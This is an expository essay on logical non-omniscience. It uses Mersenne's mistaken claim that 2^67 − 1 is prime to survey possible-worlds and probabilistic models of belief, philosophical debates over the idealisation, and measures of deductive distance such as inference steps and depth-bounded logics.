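# Logical Non-Omniscience: Why Bounded Agents Cannot Infer Distant Propositions from Related Ones

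## Propositions, entailment and degrees of belief

Anyone who reasons can believe some things and yet fail to believe, or even deny, what follows from them. This is logical non-omniscience, and it comes with being a bounded agent, a reasoner with finite time, memory and information. Standard theories of knowledge and rational belief instead describe logically omniscient reasoners, who believe every logical consequence of their beliefs and are certain of every logical truth. Philosophers, logicians and computer scientists have tried to describe reasoners who fall short of this and still reason well. Their proposals share a small vocabulary, which a mistake in seventeenth-century arithmetic helps to explain.

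### Mersenne's number

In 1644 the French friar Marin Mersenne published a list of eleven perfect numbers in *Cogitata Physico-Mathematica*. A perfect number is a whole number equal to the sum of its proper divisors, and the smallest is 6 = 1 + 2 + 3. Euclid showed that 2^(p−1) × (2^p − 1) is perfect whenever 2^p − 1 is prime, and Euler showed around 1750 that every even perfect number has this form (Conrad, *Perfect Numbers and Mersenne Primes*). Mersenne's ninth entry therefore commits him to the claim that 2^67 − 1, or 147,573,952,589,676,412,927, is prime, which is false.

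W. W. R. Ball, a historian of mathematics, guessed that the printer had set 67 for 61, since 2^61 − 1 is prime. Archibald, in *Mersenne's Numbers*, called that guess absurd, because Mersenne repeated the claim in 1647 and gave a rule for it: 2^p − 1 is prime if p is a prime that exceeds a power of 2 with an even exponent by 3 or less. The rule is false, but Mersenne applied it correctly, since 67 = 2^6 + 3. He had certainly not tested 2^67 − 1 itself. According to PrimePages' *Mersenne Primes*, his contemporaries could see that he had not tested every number on his list, and he admitted as much. He wrote that a century would not be enough to find out, by any method then available, whether a number of 15 or 20 digits is prime, and 2^67 − 1 has 21 digits.

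The refutation came in two stages. Dickson (1919), in *History of the Theory of Numbers*, credits the French mathematician Édouard Lucas with a proof in 1876 that the number is composite (that it has divisors other than 1 and itself). Lucas had a test for primality that gives a verdict without producing any divisor. The divisors came from the American mathematician Cole (1903), in *On the Factoring of Large Numbers*:

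2^67 − 1 = 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287.

Lucas may not have had a full proof. In the body of the same volume, Dickson reports only that Lucas's long calculations indicated that 2^67 − 1 and 2^89 − 1 are composite, and 2^89 − 1 turned out to be prime. Lehmer, in *On Lucas's Test for the Primality of Mersenne's Numbers*, found much confusion in how Lucas stated and proved his tests. Lucas had what he needed to show that a number that passes is prime, but he did not take up the converse, that every prime passes, which is needed to conclude that a number that fails is composite. So if Lucas relied on his test for 2^67 − 1, as Cole assumed, his 1876 verdict was correct but rested on good but incomplete grounds. Archibald's table of discoverers lists only Cole for 2^67 − 1, but it deliberately omits anyone who showed a number composite without finding a factor. This makes 1903 look like the year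 of the refutation, though it is better described as the year of the factorisation.

Cole first searched the natural numbers up to sixteen million for a divisor and found none. He then looked for a way to write the number as a difference of two squares, since x² − y² always factors into (x + y)(x − y), and arrived at 381,015,982,504² − 380,822,274,783². According to a well-known story, he said the work took "three years of Sundays", but lecture slides from the University of Connecticut (2018) have a question mark beside this claim.

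Checking his answer takes far less time. Anyone who can do long multiplication can multiply a nine-digit number by a twelve-digit one in an afternoon. Mersenne knew how to multiply and what a prime was, and those beliefs already entailed that he was wrong. But he had no way of knowing which two numbers to multiply.

### What follows from a belief

A sentence is a string of words or symbols, and a proposition is what a sentence expresses. Mersenne's Latin sentence and its English translation express the same proposition. The distinction matters because proofs operate on sentences, while most theories of belief treat propositions as what people believe. A person may accept one sentence but not another that expresses the same proposition.

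Premises entail a conclusion when the conclusion is true in every possible case in which all the premises are true. They can do so without anyone noticing. A formal proof is a finite list of sentences in which each line is an axiom, a premise or the result of applying a stated rule to earlier lines. A reader with no insight into the subject can therefore check it line by line. The usual starting point for arithmetic is the Peano axioms, a set of basic principles about the whole numbers. With the ordinary definitions of "prime" and "composite", they entail that 2^67 − 1 is composite. A formal proof using Cole's multiplication would be long, but a competent schoolchild could check each step.

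A set of beliefs is deductively closed if it contains everything its members entail. Mersenne's beliefs were not deductively closed, because he surely accepted the ordinary principles of arithmetic, which entail that 2^67 − 1 is composite, yet he believed it was prime. His beliefs were therefore also inconsistent. In classical logic, inconsistent premises entail every sentence, but in practice his error did not spread to the rest of his arithmetic.

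Logicians often represent what someone knows with possible worlds. A possible world is a complete way things could be, at least for the matters under discussion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) illustrates the idea with Zoe, who wonders whether there is a hen in the yard and whether there is a dog. These two yes-or-no questions give four possible worlds. Zoe cannot see the yard, but she has sharp hearing, the hen always clucks and the dog never barks. When she hears clucking, she can rule out the two worlds without a hen, which leaves one world with a dog and one without. In this model, an agent knows whatever is true in all the worlds that their information leaves open, so Zoe knows that there is a hen but not whether there is a dog.

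The model also gives a simple definition of entailment, in which A entails B when B is true in every world where A is true. This works well for Zoe, because each of her four combinations is possible. But 2^67 − 1 is not prime in any possible world, so a standard model of this kind rules out Mersenne's mistaken belief that it is.

### Degrees of belief

People also hold beliefs with varying degrees of confidence, including beliefs about mathematics. Cole's method for factoring a number began with a table of remainders. He wrote that if repeated attempts to reduce the table to single primes fail, there is a "strong presumption amounting almost to certainty" that the number is composite. He had this degree of confidence about 2^67 − 1 before he found a factor, and he cited Lucas's earlier conclusion that it was composite as a further reason for confidence.

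A credence is a degree of belief, given as a number from 0 (certainty that the proposition is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). A credence below 1 can be sensible even after finishing a calculation. Lucas announced that 2^127 − 1 is prime but admitted, as Archibald records, that he had verified it only once. He was right about that number but wrong about 2^89 − 1. Conrad reports that when Raphael Robinson checked numbers of this form by computer in 1952, he found errors in the hand calculations for five of them, though all five were composite as claimed.

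The probability axioms say how a person's credences should fit together. Writing P(A) for the credence in A, they require that

1. P(A) is never less than 0;
2. P(A) = 1 if A is a logical truth;
3. P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) if A and B cannot both be true.

Credences that obey the axioms are called coherent. The axioms imply that P(A) and P(not-A) add up to 1, and that if A entails B, P(A) cannot exceed P(B). B can be true either with A or without it, so P(B) = P(A and B) + P(B and not-A). When A entails B, "A and B" is equivalent to A, so P(B) = P(A) + P(B and not-A), and the last term is at least 0.

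The conditional credence P(A | B) is the credence in A on the supposition that B is true. It equals P(A and B) divided by P(B), provided P(B) is above 0. The usual rule for learning is that someone who finds out that B is true, and nothing more, should adopt P(A | B) as their new credence in A.

One well-known argument that credences should obey these axioms appeals to betting. It assumes that a person with credence 0.6 in A will buy or sell, for 60 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if A is true and nothing otherwise. A Dutch book is a set of bets, each acceptable to the person at their own prices, that loses them money whatever happens. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) trace Dutch book arguments for probability theory to Frank Ramsey in 1931 and Bruno de Finetti in 1937.

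Suppose, with invented figures, that Mersenne had credence 0.9 that 2^67 − 1 is prime and credence 0.3 that it is composite. A bookmaker sells him two tickets for a total of $1.20, one that pays $1 if the number is prime and one that pays $1 if it is composite. Exactly one ticket pays out, so he loses 20 cents. The bookmaker only needs to know that the number is either prime or composite.

If Mersenne's second credence is 0.1 instead, the two credences add up to 1, as they should. They are still incoherent if truths of arithmetic count as logical truths, as they usually do in work on this subject, because the second axiom then requires credence 1 in "composite". There is also still a Dutch book, because a bookmaker can sell him the ticket on "prime" for 90 cents and never have to pay out. But no bookmaker in 1644 could have known that this bet was safe. Mersenne's loss is as certain as in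 the first case, but it would be harsh to call him irrational for accepting the bet, because he could have avoided it only with a calculation that nobody at the time knew how to carry out.

### Empirical and logical uncertainty

Mersenne's ignorance differed from the more familiar kind, and Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate the difference with a computer. The computer has one input wire and one output wire, and we know exactly what program it runs. We may still be unsure of the output because the input depends on a coin toss we did not see. Or we may know the input but not have worked out what the program does with it. For example, the program might compute whether the 87,653rd digit of π is odd or even, which few people know offhand.

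Uncertainty about the coin is empirical uncertainty, which only new information about the world can remove. Uncertainty about the digit is logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what follows from the information one already has. More thinking could remove it without any new observation. Most practical questions involve both, since people are unsure how the world is and what that implies. Probability theory offers a worked-out method for empirical uncertainty, the rule for learning given above, but has no comparable method for logical uncertainty.

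Observation can still help answer a logical question. We could look the digit up, or run the program and read the output. Cole drew some of his confidence from what another mathematician, Lucas, had announced. His uncertainty was still logical, because calculation alone could have removed it.

### How hard a question is to compute

"More thinking could remove it" doesn't specify how much more thinking is needed. Complexity theory, the branch of computer science that measures the work a problem requires, provides terms for describing that amount. A problem here is a family of questions, such as "is N composite?" for every whole number N.

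A problem is computable if some fixed step-by-step procedure answers every question in the family correctly and always stops, however long it takes. Not every problem is computable. A machine can print the theorems of Peano arithmetic one after another forever, but no procedure can determine, for every sentence, whether that sentence will ever appear on the list.

Computability is a weak requirement, since a procedure that runs for a billion years satisfies it. A problem is solvable in polynomial time if some procedure answers each question within a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the question's length, such as n² or n³ for a question n symbols long. Long multiplication meets this standard, because numbers with twice as many digits take about four times the work. Trying every possible divisor of a number in turn fails it, because every two extra digits can multiply the work by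 ten. For a prime the size of 2^67 − 1, the procedure would have to try divisors up to the square root, which is about 12 billion.

NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a proof that someone can check in polynomial time, whether or not anyone can find it quickly. "Is N composite?" belongs to NP, because a factor is such a proof. Co-NP is the class in which every "no" has such a proof, and "is N prime?" belongs to it for the same reason. Mathematicians have had a polynomial-time test for primality since 2002, so both questions can also be answered in polynomial time, which membership in NP or co-NP alone doesn't guarantee. But nobody has published a polynomial-time method for finding the factors on an ordinary computer. Lucas showed that 2^67 − 1 is composite without finding its factors, and Cole presented them 27 years later.

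Deciding whether a formula built from simple sentences with "and", "or" and "not" can be true is a problem in NP, since an assignment of true and false to the simple sentences that makes the formula true is the proof. Deciding whether premises of this sort entail a conclusion is a problem in co-NP, since an assignment that makes the premises true and the conclusion false proves that the premises do not entail the conclusion. The obvious method for both problems is to check every assignment. Zoe's two sentences allow four assignments, but fifty sentences allow more than a thousand trillion.

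A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time solution to it would yield one for every problem in NP. Deciding whether any assignment makes a formula true is NP-hard. So is the entailment problem, because such an assignment exists exactly when the formula does not entail a contradiction. Most researchers believe that no NP-hard problem has a polynomial-time solution, but this is unproven. Even if they are right, the claim concerns the worst cases as questions grow longer, and implies little about any single question. Mersenne's list also included 2^257 − 1, a composite number of 78 digits, and Conrad notes that the website Wolfram Alpha now factors it in a few seconds.

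## Logical omniscience: what standard models assume

Standard models of belief, whether they use possible worlds or probabilities, describe logically omniscient agents. This omniscience is a side effect of how the models define belief and credence.

### Possible worlds

Jaakko Hintikka set out the possible-worlds model of knowledge and belief in his 1962 book *Knowledge and Belief*. In this model, an agent believes A when A is true in every world the agent has not ruled out. Knowledge works the same way, except that the actual world must be among those not ruled out, so nobody can know a falsehood.

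Suppose that an agent believes A, and that A entails B.

1. A is true in every open world, by the definition of belief.
2. B is true in every world where A is true, by the definition of entailment.
3. So B is true in every open world.
4. So the agent believes B.

This argument holds however hard it is to derive B from A, and it holds for a hundred premises or none. With no premises, it implies that every agent believes every logical truth, even one too long for anyone to read, because a logical truth is true in every world.

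The model does even worse with Mersenne. Since 2^67 − 1 is prime in no possible world, he can believe that it is prime only if no worlds are open to him. But then every sentence is trivially true in all his open worlds, so he believes every sentence, including that 6 is odd. The model can therefore describe him as right about the number or as believing everything, but not as having made one mistake in arithmetic.

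### Probability

If A entails B, a coherent agent's credence in A cannot exceed their credence in B. Elga and Rayo say in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience* (2021) that credences "respect" an entailment when they satisfy this inequality. Coherent credences respect all entailments, including those that nobody has discovered.

Let D be whichever of "the 87,653rd digit of π is odd" and "the 87,653rd digit of π is even" is true. D is true in every possible world, including every world where 1 + 1 = 2, so "1 + 1 = 2" entails D. A coherent agent's probabilities must therefore satisfy P(1 + 1 = 2) ≤ P(D). Since P(1 + 1 = 2) is 1, P(D) is also 1, and the agent must be as sure of D as of 1 + 1 = 2.

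Such an agent also has no way to learn D. For any evidence E with a credence above 0, "D and E" is equivalent to E, so P(D | E) = P(E)/P(E) = 1, the same as before the evidence came in. When Lucas announced that 2^67 − 1 is composite, a coherent reader would have had no reason to become more confident that it was. Cole did treat the announcement as a reason, which seems sensible.

Anyone certain of the axioms of arithmetic must be certain of D, even if truths of arithmetic are not logical truths. Smithies (2015), in *Ideal Rationality and Logical Omniscience*, notes that logicians usually define logic so that it excludes arithmetic. But a proof of D uses finitely many axioms of arithmetic, and "if these axioms are true, then D" is a logical truth even in this narrow sense. The agent's credence in D must therefore be at least as high as their credence that all those axioms are true.

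Counting every necessary truth as a logical truth makes the category too broad. Many philosophers think that water is necessarily H2O, but chemists had to discover this, and it was not irrational to be unsure of it beforehand. Smithies reports a compromise by the philosopher David Chalmers, on which coherence requires certainty about whatever ideal reasoning could establish conclusively without observation. This standard still requires certainty about the digit of π.

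### Six forms of closure

"Logical omniscience" covers several conditions of very different strength. *Logical omniscience as infeasibility* (Artemov and Kuznets, 2014) lists six, taken from the 1995 textbook *Reasoning About Knowledge* by Ronald Fagin and three co-authors.

| Form of closure | What the agent must know | Reasoning required |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of valid formulas | Every logical truth | Unlimited |
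| Logical implication | B, if the agent knows A and A entails B | Unlimited |
| Logical equivalence | B, if the agent knows A, and A and B entail each other | Unlimited |
| Valid implication | B, if the agent knows A and "if A then B" is a logical truth | Unlimited |
| Material implication | B, if the agent knows A and also knows "if A then B" | One step |
| Conjunction | "A and B", if the agent knows A and knows B | One step |

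Valid implication resembles material implication, under which the agent already knows the conditional "if A then B" and only has to apply it. But under valid implication, the conditional only has to be a logical truth, which may take centuries to discover. Artemov and Kuznets connect the two one-step forms with rationality because these forms describe simple inferences that we expect of any competent reasoner.

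Knowledge of valid formulas and closure under material implication together imply the rest of the table. If A entails B, then "if A then B" is a logical truth, so the agent knows it. If the agent also knows A, then by closure it knows B. Almost every proposed logic of knowledge contains both principles and therefore describes logically omniscient agents.

Artemov and Kuznets use games to illustrate the gap between these agents and real ones. An omniscient agent would know a chess strategy that never loses from any position where such a strategy exists. No person or computer has worked one out from the opening. Noughts and crosses has a far smaller search space and well-known strategies for avoiding a loss, yet adults sometimes lose at it. The rules of both games determine the best moves, so every agent in Hintikka's model knows them. The model therefore cannot explain why chess is harder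 than noughts and crosses, or why anyone loses at noughts and crosses.

This is separate from the dispute about closure in the literature on scepticism. In that dispute, Fred Dretske and Robert Nozick argued that even a perfect logician, who believes every consequence of what she knows, may fail to *know* some of those consequences.

### Defences of the idealisation

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hintikka wrote in 1962 that it is "clearly inadmissible" to infer that someone knows q just because they know p and q follows from p. He kept his rules anyway, but took them to identify statements he called indefensible. Jago (2006) reconstructs this reply in *Hintikka and Cresswell on Logical Omniscience*. Suppose a student says that she knows the axioms of a theory but doesn't know whether a certain theorem is true. Her statement is indefensible if we can show her, by an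 argument she would accept, that the theorem follows from the axioms, because it would then be irrational for her to keep saying it.

Jago argues that the rules of Hintikka's logic do not pick out the inferences an agent would accept. Almost anyone will accept, with little or no argument, that nothing can be red all over and green all over at once, but this is not a truth of the logic. The logic also contains entailments that some agents would never accept, because the sentences are too long for any physical being to take in, or because the agent is an intuitionist, a logician who rejects certain classical rules of proof. Hintikka could repair the definition by requiring only that a proof exists, whether or not the agent would accept it. But the defence would then be circular, because it would claim that knowing p brings knowledge of q whenever q is provable from p, on the grounds that q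 is provable from p. Roderick Chisholm noticed this circularity in a review article of 1963.

By 1975 Hintikka had changed his view. He now presented the problem as four claims that cannot all be true:

- an agent knows A just when A is true in every world that is possible for all the agent knows;
- some agents know A and do not know B, although A entails B;
- a sentence is a logical truth just when it is true in every possible world;
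- every world that is possible for all an agent knows is logically possible.

Hintikka gave up the last claim. A defender of omniscience could instead deny that anyone ever misses a consequence, arguing that a valid argument's conclusion contains nothing beyond its premises. Jago answers that mathematicians clearly learned something when they first saw a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

Many logicians keep Hintikka's original model and take it to describe implicit knowledge, the information available to an agent in principle. Artemov and Kuznets point out that a large whole number already carries all the information needed to compute its factors. On this reading, Mersenne implicitly knew Cole's factors in 1644. The reading is useful for working out what follows from a body of information, but not for predicting what people will say or do. Certain codes, for example, are safe only because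 an eavesdropper who has a large number cannot extract its factors, even though he implicitly knows them. The implicit reading also works better for ignorance than for error. Since Mersenne's beliefs were inconsistent, he would implicitly have believed everything.

A more modest defence is that all models simplify. Physicists study frictionless planes, and ecologists treat population size as a continuous quantity. Yap (2014), in *Idealization, epistemic logic, and epistemology*, makes the comparison with frictionless planes and concludes that agents who know every tautology are unsuitable for studying some phenomena and entirely appropriate for others. That seems right, but it leaves open which phenomena are which. Robert Stalnaker had given a partial answer in 1991, in *The Problem of Logical Omniscience, I*. He argued that the idealisation distorts every situation in which agents reason,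 because an omniscient agent never has to calculate or deliberate about what her aims and beliefs imply.

Stalnaker also warned against treating failures of omniscience as plain data. Schwarz restates the warning in *Logical omniscience*, pointing out that "credence" is a theorist's term and that we actually observe people saying "I don't know the 12th digit of π" or playing badly at chess. Such remarks sometimes express ignorance about words. A man outdoors in a T-shirt may say he doesn't know whether it is warmer than 50 degrees Fahrenheit, yet be sure that it is warmer than 10 degrees Celsius, which is the same temperature, because he doesn't know the Fahrenheit scale. Similarly, someone who doesn't know whether a dodecahedron has 12 faces may not know what "dodecahedron" means.

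Schwarz thinks that many cases are not like this, which is a problem for the standard models. He imagines making a chess move that lets his opponent checkmate him in two. He knew where the opponent's bishop could go, how he himself could reply, and what the opponent could do after each reply. He had all the information but had not put it together, so a friend who explained the mistake would tell him nothing new about chess or about words.

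### Is it a fault to miss a consequence?

The philosopher Isaac Levi defends omniscience as a standard people take on by holding beliefs. In *The Fixation of Belief and Its Undoing* (1991), he treats a belief as a commitment, comparable to a promise. Someone who fully believes the axioms of arithmetic is committed to all their consequences, including those he will never work out. When he fails to recognise one, his performance falls short of his commitment, a defect that training or better tools might reduce. On this view, the standard models describe what agents are committed to believing.

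Haim Gaifman (2004), in *Reasoning with Limited Resources and Assigning Probabilities to Arithmetical Statements*, instead treats deduction as something that uses up time and effort, as other kinds of inquiry do, and has no special priority over them. Suppose an engineer has one hour left before she must decide whether to close a bridge. She can finish a long calculation from figures she already has, or she can go and measure a beam. If the measurement is more likely to reveal a danger, she should measure. Gaifman's position implies that leaving the calculation unfinished is then no more a fault than leaving the beam unmeasured would have been.

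Levi can agree that she should measure, since having a commitment does not settle when to act on it. He and Gaifman disagree about whether the unfinished calculation is a defect. The number of consequences favours Gaifman. Anyone who believes that it is raining is committed to "it is raining or Mersenne was a Dane", and to infinitely many other sentences of this form. It is hard to see how never thinking of them makes a person a worse reasoner. Levi's position is stronger when a consequence conflicts with something the agent believes. If someone had shown Mersenne the two factors of 2^67 − 1, he would have had to give up his claim, and he could not have objected that he had never agreed to the multiplication.

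### Watson and the note

Elga and Rayo's example makes the disagreement matter to a decision. Professor Moriarty has given John Watson a difficult logic problem and will explode a bomb unless Watson gives the right answer by noon. Watson has never thought about the problem, experienced logicians need hours to solve it, and noon is seconds away. He then learns that Moriarty has accidentally left the answer on a note within easy reach. Looking at it takes a tiny bit of extra effort. Elga and Rayo think it obvious that Watson may rationally look, but standard decision theory implies that he may not:

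1. Watson's degrees of belief are coherent.
2. The solution to the problem is a logical truth, so coherent degrees of belief give it credence 1.
3. Someone who is already certain of the solution gains nothing by reading it.
4. Reading it costs a little effort.
5. A rational agent takes the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by the agent's credence in each.
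6. So it is irrational for Watson to look at the note.

An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on the second premise. Suppose there are ten possible answers, survival is worth 1,000 units to Watson, and the effort of looking subtracts 1. If he is certain of the solution, answering at once is worth 1,000 and looking is worth 999. If he instead gives each answer a credence of 0.1 and trusts the note, looking is still worth 999, but answering at once is worth only 100. The real Watson is in the second situation, which the theory cannot describe.

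The second premise is hard to avoid because it holds whether credences attach to sentences or to propositions. A sentence that states the solution is a logical truth, and the proposition it expresses is necessary. Watson may understand every word of the problem, just as Schwarz understood the rules of chess, so it is hard to say, as a follower of Stalnaker might, that Watson is really unsure which words express the truth.

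Rejecting the first premise means changing the theory. In 1967, Ian Hacking proposed relaxing the probability axioms for agents like Watson. Elga and Rayo give Watson several coherent credence functions, each for different circumstances. The alternative is to accept the conclusion and explain why it sounds so wrong.

### Ideal and everyday standards

Smithies takes that course and applies it to an example from the philosopher David Christensen that has the same structure. Christensen imagines proving a fairly complex theorem of logic and checking the proof several times. He is extremely confident, but he should not bet his house against a nickel that the proof is correct. If the house is worth $300,000, even a one-in-a-million doubt makes this a bad bet, because the expected loss is about 30 cents and the gain is only 5 cents. If he were certain, as coherence requires, the bet would gain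 him a nickel at no risk.

Smithies distinguishes two standards of rationality. Ideal standards set aside human limitations and require Christensen to take the bet, while everyday standards allow for those limitations and require him to refuse it. Ideal standards would likewise require Watson to give the right answer at once, but everyday standards would let him look. Elga and Rayo expect this reply and do not try to refute it. They ask us to accept only that it is reasonable in *some* sense for Watson to look, because standard decision theory rules out even that.

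Nobody can be logically omniscient, since there are infinitely many logical truths and no procedure can decide, for every sentence, whether it is one of them. Smithies argues that rationality can still require this ideal, because we already call people irrational for things they cannot help. For example, patients with Capgras delusion cannot shake the belief that an impostor has replaced their husband or wife, but the belief is still irrational. Christensen similarly writes that in epistemology "we need not grade on effort". Smithies adds that people ought to meet the ideal, whether or not they can, in a thin sense of "ought", while a thick sense, tied to praise and blame, covers only what they are able to do.

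Richard Foley raises a more troublesome objection. Knowing every empirical fact is also an ideal that people can approach more or less closely, but nobody thinks it irrational of Zoe not to know whether there is a dog in the yard. Why should ignorance of logic be different? Christensen answers with an example. Kelly knows that a grizzly bear cub is close by and that such cubs put anyone near them in danger, but she never concludes that she is in danger herself. Cherry also knows how dangerous cubs are, but has no idea that Kelly is near one. Neither woman realises that Kelly is in danger, but only Kelly has reasoned badly. Christensen argues that correcting every mistake like Kelly's leads, in the limit, to logical omniscience, while no correction of bad reasoning leads to empirical omniscience.

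Kelly, however, missed a single step that would have taken no effort and might have saved her life. Gaifman could agree that she was at fault. Her case supports closure under material implication, but gives much weaker support to forms of closure that require unlimited reasoning. Watson's failure to do several hours of logic in a few seconds does not seem to be a more extreme version of the same fault.

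Smithies also describes a victim whom a demon has deceived into believing that contradictions are true. She seems irrational in a way that a victim of false sensory experiences does not. This example too concerns elementary logic, but Smithies suspects that the ideal extends beyond logic to everything that reasoning alone can establish. Michael Titelbaum defends the related claim that mistakes about what rationality requires are themselves failures of rationality.

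If the ideal is to matter to people who cannot reach it, it should help to explain what is reasonable for them. But Smithies shows that credences are not always better the closer they are to the ideal ones. Imagine a list of 50 theorems and 50 negations of theorems, all so complicated that you can do no better than chance at telling them apart. The ideal credences are 1 for each theorem and 0 for each negation, but it is reasonable for you to give every sentence 0.5. Being more confident in the theorems would bring you closer to the ideal, but only by luck.

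Smithies therefore measures how close a credence is to the ideal by the quality of the reasoning behind it. Everyday standards rank a person's options in the same order as ideal standards, but exclude any option the person cannot take on the basis of good enough reasoning. For example, a squash player who has just suffered a humiliating defeat should ideally shake his opponent's hand, but if he is so angry that he might hit his opponent with the racquet, he should leave the court.

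This gives the right result for Watson. Answering correctly at once is the best option, but he could do it only by luck, so he should take the next best and look at the note. The approach is less helpful for degrees of confidence. Lucas had checked only once that 2^127 − 1 is prime, and he knew that such calculations sometimes go wrong. The ideal credence was 1 before he began, and it would still have been 1 after ten checks. How much the tenth check should have raised his confidence depends on how reliable his calculations were, and an ideal reasoner's credences contain no information about that.

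## How far a conclusion lies from its premises

An ideal reasoner gives credence 1 to a theorem whether its proof takes two lines or two thousand pages. A bounded agent may recognize a theorem with a short proof at once but never reach one with a long proof. Deductive distance is how much reasoning separates a conclusion from its premises. Logicians and philosophers have measured it in symbols, time and steps, and these measures often differ on which conclusions count as close.

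### Symbols, time and steps

The length of the shortest proof, counted in symbols, reflects the work of checking a proof once it is found. The work of finding a proof is the time, or the number of basic operations, that a given method takes to produce one. The number of steps is how many times a proof applies a rule of inference, such as the rule that lets us infer A from "A and B".

Anyone who finds a proof must also write it out, and each step adds at least one symbol. The work of finding a proof is therefore at least the length of the shortest proof, which is at least the smallest number of steps needed. These three quantities can differ enormously. A single step may involve a sentence a million symbols long, so a proof with few steps can still be very long. Finding a proof can also take far more work than writing it out. Suppose, with invented figures, that a reasoner can always apply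 a rule in ten different ways and that the only proof takes 20 steps. A reader could check those 20 lines in a few minutes, but a machine that tried a billion sequences of steps every second could need more than three thousand years to try them all. Similarly, it took a long search to find the short multiplication that refutes Mersenne's claim about his number.

Every measure of distance also depends on which rules and known results the reasoner may use, so a claim about distance is incomplete unless it specifies them. For example, a reasoner who may cite a known result needs only one line for it, however long the original proof was.

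For an agent who has to act, the time it takes to find the proof usually matters most. In *On the Epistemic Foundations of Agent Theories*, Ho describes a travelling salesman who implicitly knows the shortest route through all his towns, because the map determines it, but can't use that knowledge until he has worked out the route. Ho therefore replaces "the agent knows F" with "the agent knows F within x units of time", meaning that the agent, if asked about F, can reliably arrive at "yes" in that time. If answering a certain kind of question takes f(l) operations for a question l symbols long, an agent should have the answer within c × f(l) units of time, where c depends on the agent's speed.

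The word "reliably" excludes an agent who could reach the answer only by a lucky choice of steps. Ho also counts looking something up or asking an expert as ways to reach an answer. On this definition, once Watson has noticed the note, he knows the solution to Moriarty's problem within a few seconds.

### Counting the steps

Skipper and Bjerring, in *Bayesianism for non-ideal agents*, measure distance in inference steps. They fix a set R of inference rules and say that premises n-entail a conclusion if it follows from them in at most n applications of those rules. The number n represents the agent's resources. An agent with n = 0 can infer nothing new, and a larger n describes a more capable reasoner.

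The paper's example uses one rule, which lets us infer either half of an "and" sentence. The example starts from the sentence (A ∧ B) ∧ (A ∧ B), where ∧ means "and".

1. One application of the rule gives A ∧ B, so (A ∧ B) ∧ (A ∧ B) 1-entails A ∧ B.
2. One application to A ∧ B gives A, so A ∧ B 1-entails A.
3. No single application takes us from (A ∧ B) ∧ (A ∧ B) to A, so the original sentence does not 1-entail A. It does 2-entail it.

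Ordinary entailment is transitive: if A entails B and B entails C, then A entails C. The example shows that n-entailment is not. If A i-entails B and B j-entails C, we can conclude only that A (i + j)-entails C. Someone could therefore recognize every one-step entailment and still not see that the conclusion of a long argument follows from its premises.

An agent who can derive a conclusion in three steps can also derive it in four, so raising n never puts a conclusion out of reach. If R is a complete set of rules for classical logic, every classical entailment is an n-entailment for some large enough n, so an agent with no limit on n would be logically omniscient.

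But n-entailment counts only the steps on the shortest route, and an agent may take a different one. Artemov and Kuznets raise this objection to a step-counting logic in Ho's doctoral thesis. An agent with time for n steps may follow a bad strategy or do nothing, and know no more at the end than at the beginning. An agent can even have infinitely many conclusions to choose from at a single step, if R contains the rule that lets us infer "A or X" from A, for any sentence X.

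### Steps of unequal difficulty

Skipper and Bjerring describe an employee who wants to ask for a pay rise. He knows that his boss is in a generous mood only if she took her bike to work, and he sees that her bike is not in the rack. He concludes that she is not in a generous mood and puts off his request. This inference, from "if A then B" and "not B" to "not A", is called modus tollens. The more familiar modus ponens goes from "if A then B" and "A" to "B".

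Modus ponens and modus tollens each take one step if R contains both rules, but people find modus tollens harder. Solaki illustrates this in *A Dynamic Epistemic Logic for Resource-Bounded Agents* with cards that have a number on one side and a colour on the other. Alice knows that any card with an even number on one side is red on the other. When she sees an 8, modus ponens tells her that the back is red. When she sees a brown card, she needs modus tollens to work out that the number on the back is odd. In the Wason selection task, people see four such cards (3, 8, red and brown) and are asked which ones they must turn over to test the rule. Most people fail to pick the correct cards, which are the 8 and the brown one.

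Solaki therefore assigns each rule an amount of time, memory, attention or another limited resource, which is subtracted from what the agent has left each time it uses the rule. For example, Alice may have enough time for modus ponens but not for modus tollens. Solaki's proposal follows the philosopher Christopher Cherniak, who argued in 1986 that a theory of what agents can feasibly infer must rank inferences by difficulty.

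She may also lack the rule of modus tollens, which some psychologists think the mind doesn't have. The employee would then need a roundabout argument: suppose the boss is generous; then her bike is here; but it isn't; so the boss is not generous. She would need several steps to reach a conclusion that takes one step with the rule.

Ricco, Von Monteza and colleagues (2026) studied how people are influenced by whether a conclusion follows when they are asked to judge only whether it is believable. In two experiments with college students, this automatic influence of logic was weaker for more complex inferences. The researchers treated modus tollens as more complex than modus ponens, and also varied how the conclusion was worded. Each problem required a single inference, so the results concern the difficulty of a step, not the number of steps.

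### Suppositions inside suppositions

In sudoku, some squares are forced by the numbers already on the grid, while others can be filled only by pencilling in a trial number and seeing where it leads. D'Agostino, Finger and Gabbay (2013), in *Semantics and proof-theory of depth bounded Boolean logics*, measure the distance between premises and conclusion by how many trial assumptions of this sort a reasoner must have open at once.

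At depth 0, the reasoner makes no such assumptions. She may conclude that a sentence is true or false only when the information she already has settles it by the meaning of a single connective. For example, if "p or q" is true and p is false, then q is true. D'Agostino and colleagues give a procedure that breaks the premises and the conclusion into their parts, marks the parts whose truth values the reasoner has, and uses those values to settle others until no more can be settled. It examines each part at most once, and its running time grows no faster than the square of the problem's length, so depth-0 reasoning is easy in the sense of complexity theory.

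It is also incomplete. Take the premises "p or q", "if p then r" and "if q then r". They entail r, but at depth 0 the reasoner is stuck, because none of them settles whether p, q or r is true. She has to divide the problem into cases:

- Suppose p is true. Then r is true, by the second premise.
- Suppose p is false. Then q is true, by the first premise, and r is true, by the third.

One of these suppositions must hold, so r is true. D'Agostino and colleagues call such a supposition virtual information, because the reasoner uses it without possessing it. This proof has depth 1. It would have depth 2 if one of the cases had to be divided into further cases.

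Raising the permitted depth produces a series of stronger and stronger logics that together include every inference of classical propositional logic. Each fixed depth still allows a polynomial-time procedure, provided we also restrict which sentences the reasoner may suppose and which she may write down as conclusions. Going deeper takes more computation, since twenty nested suppositions with two cases each can produce more than a million cases.

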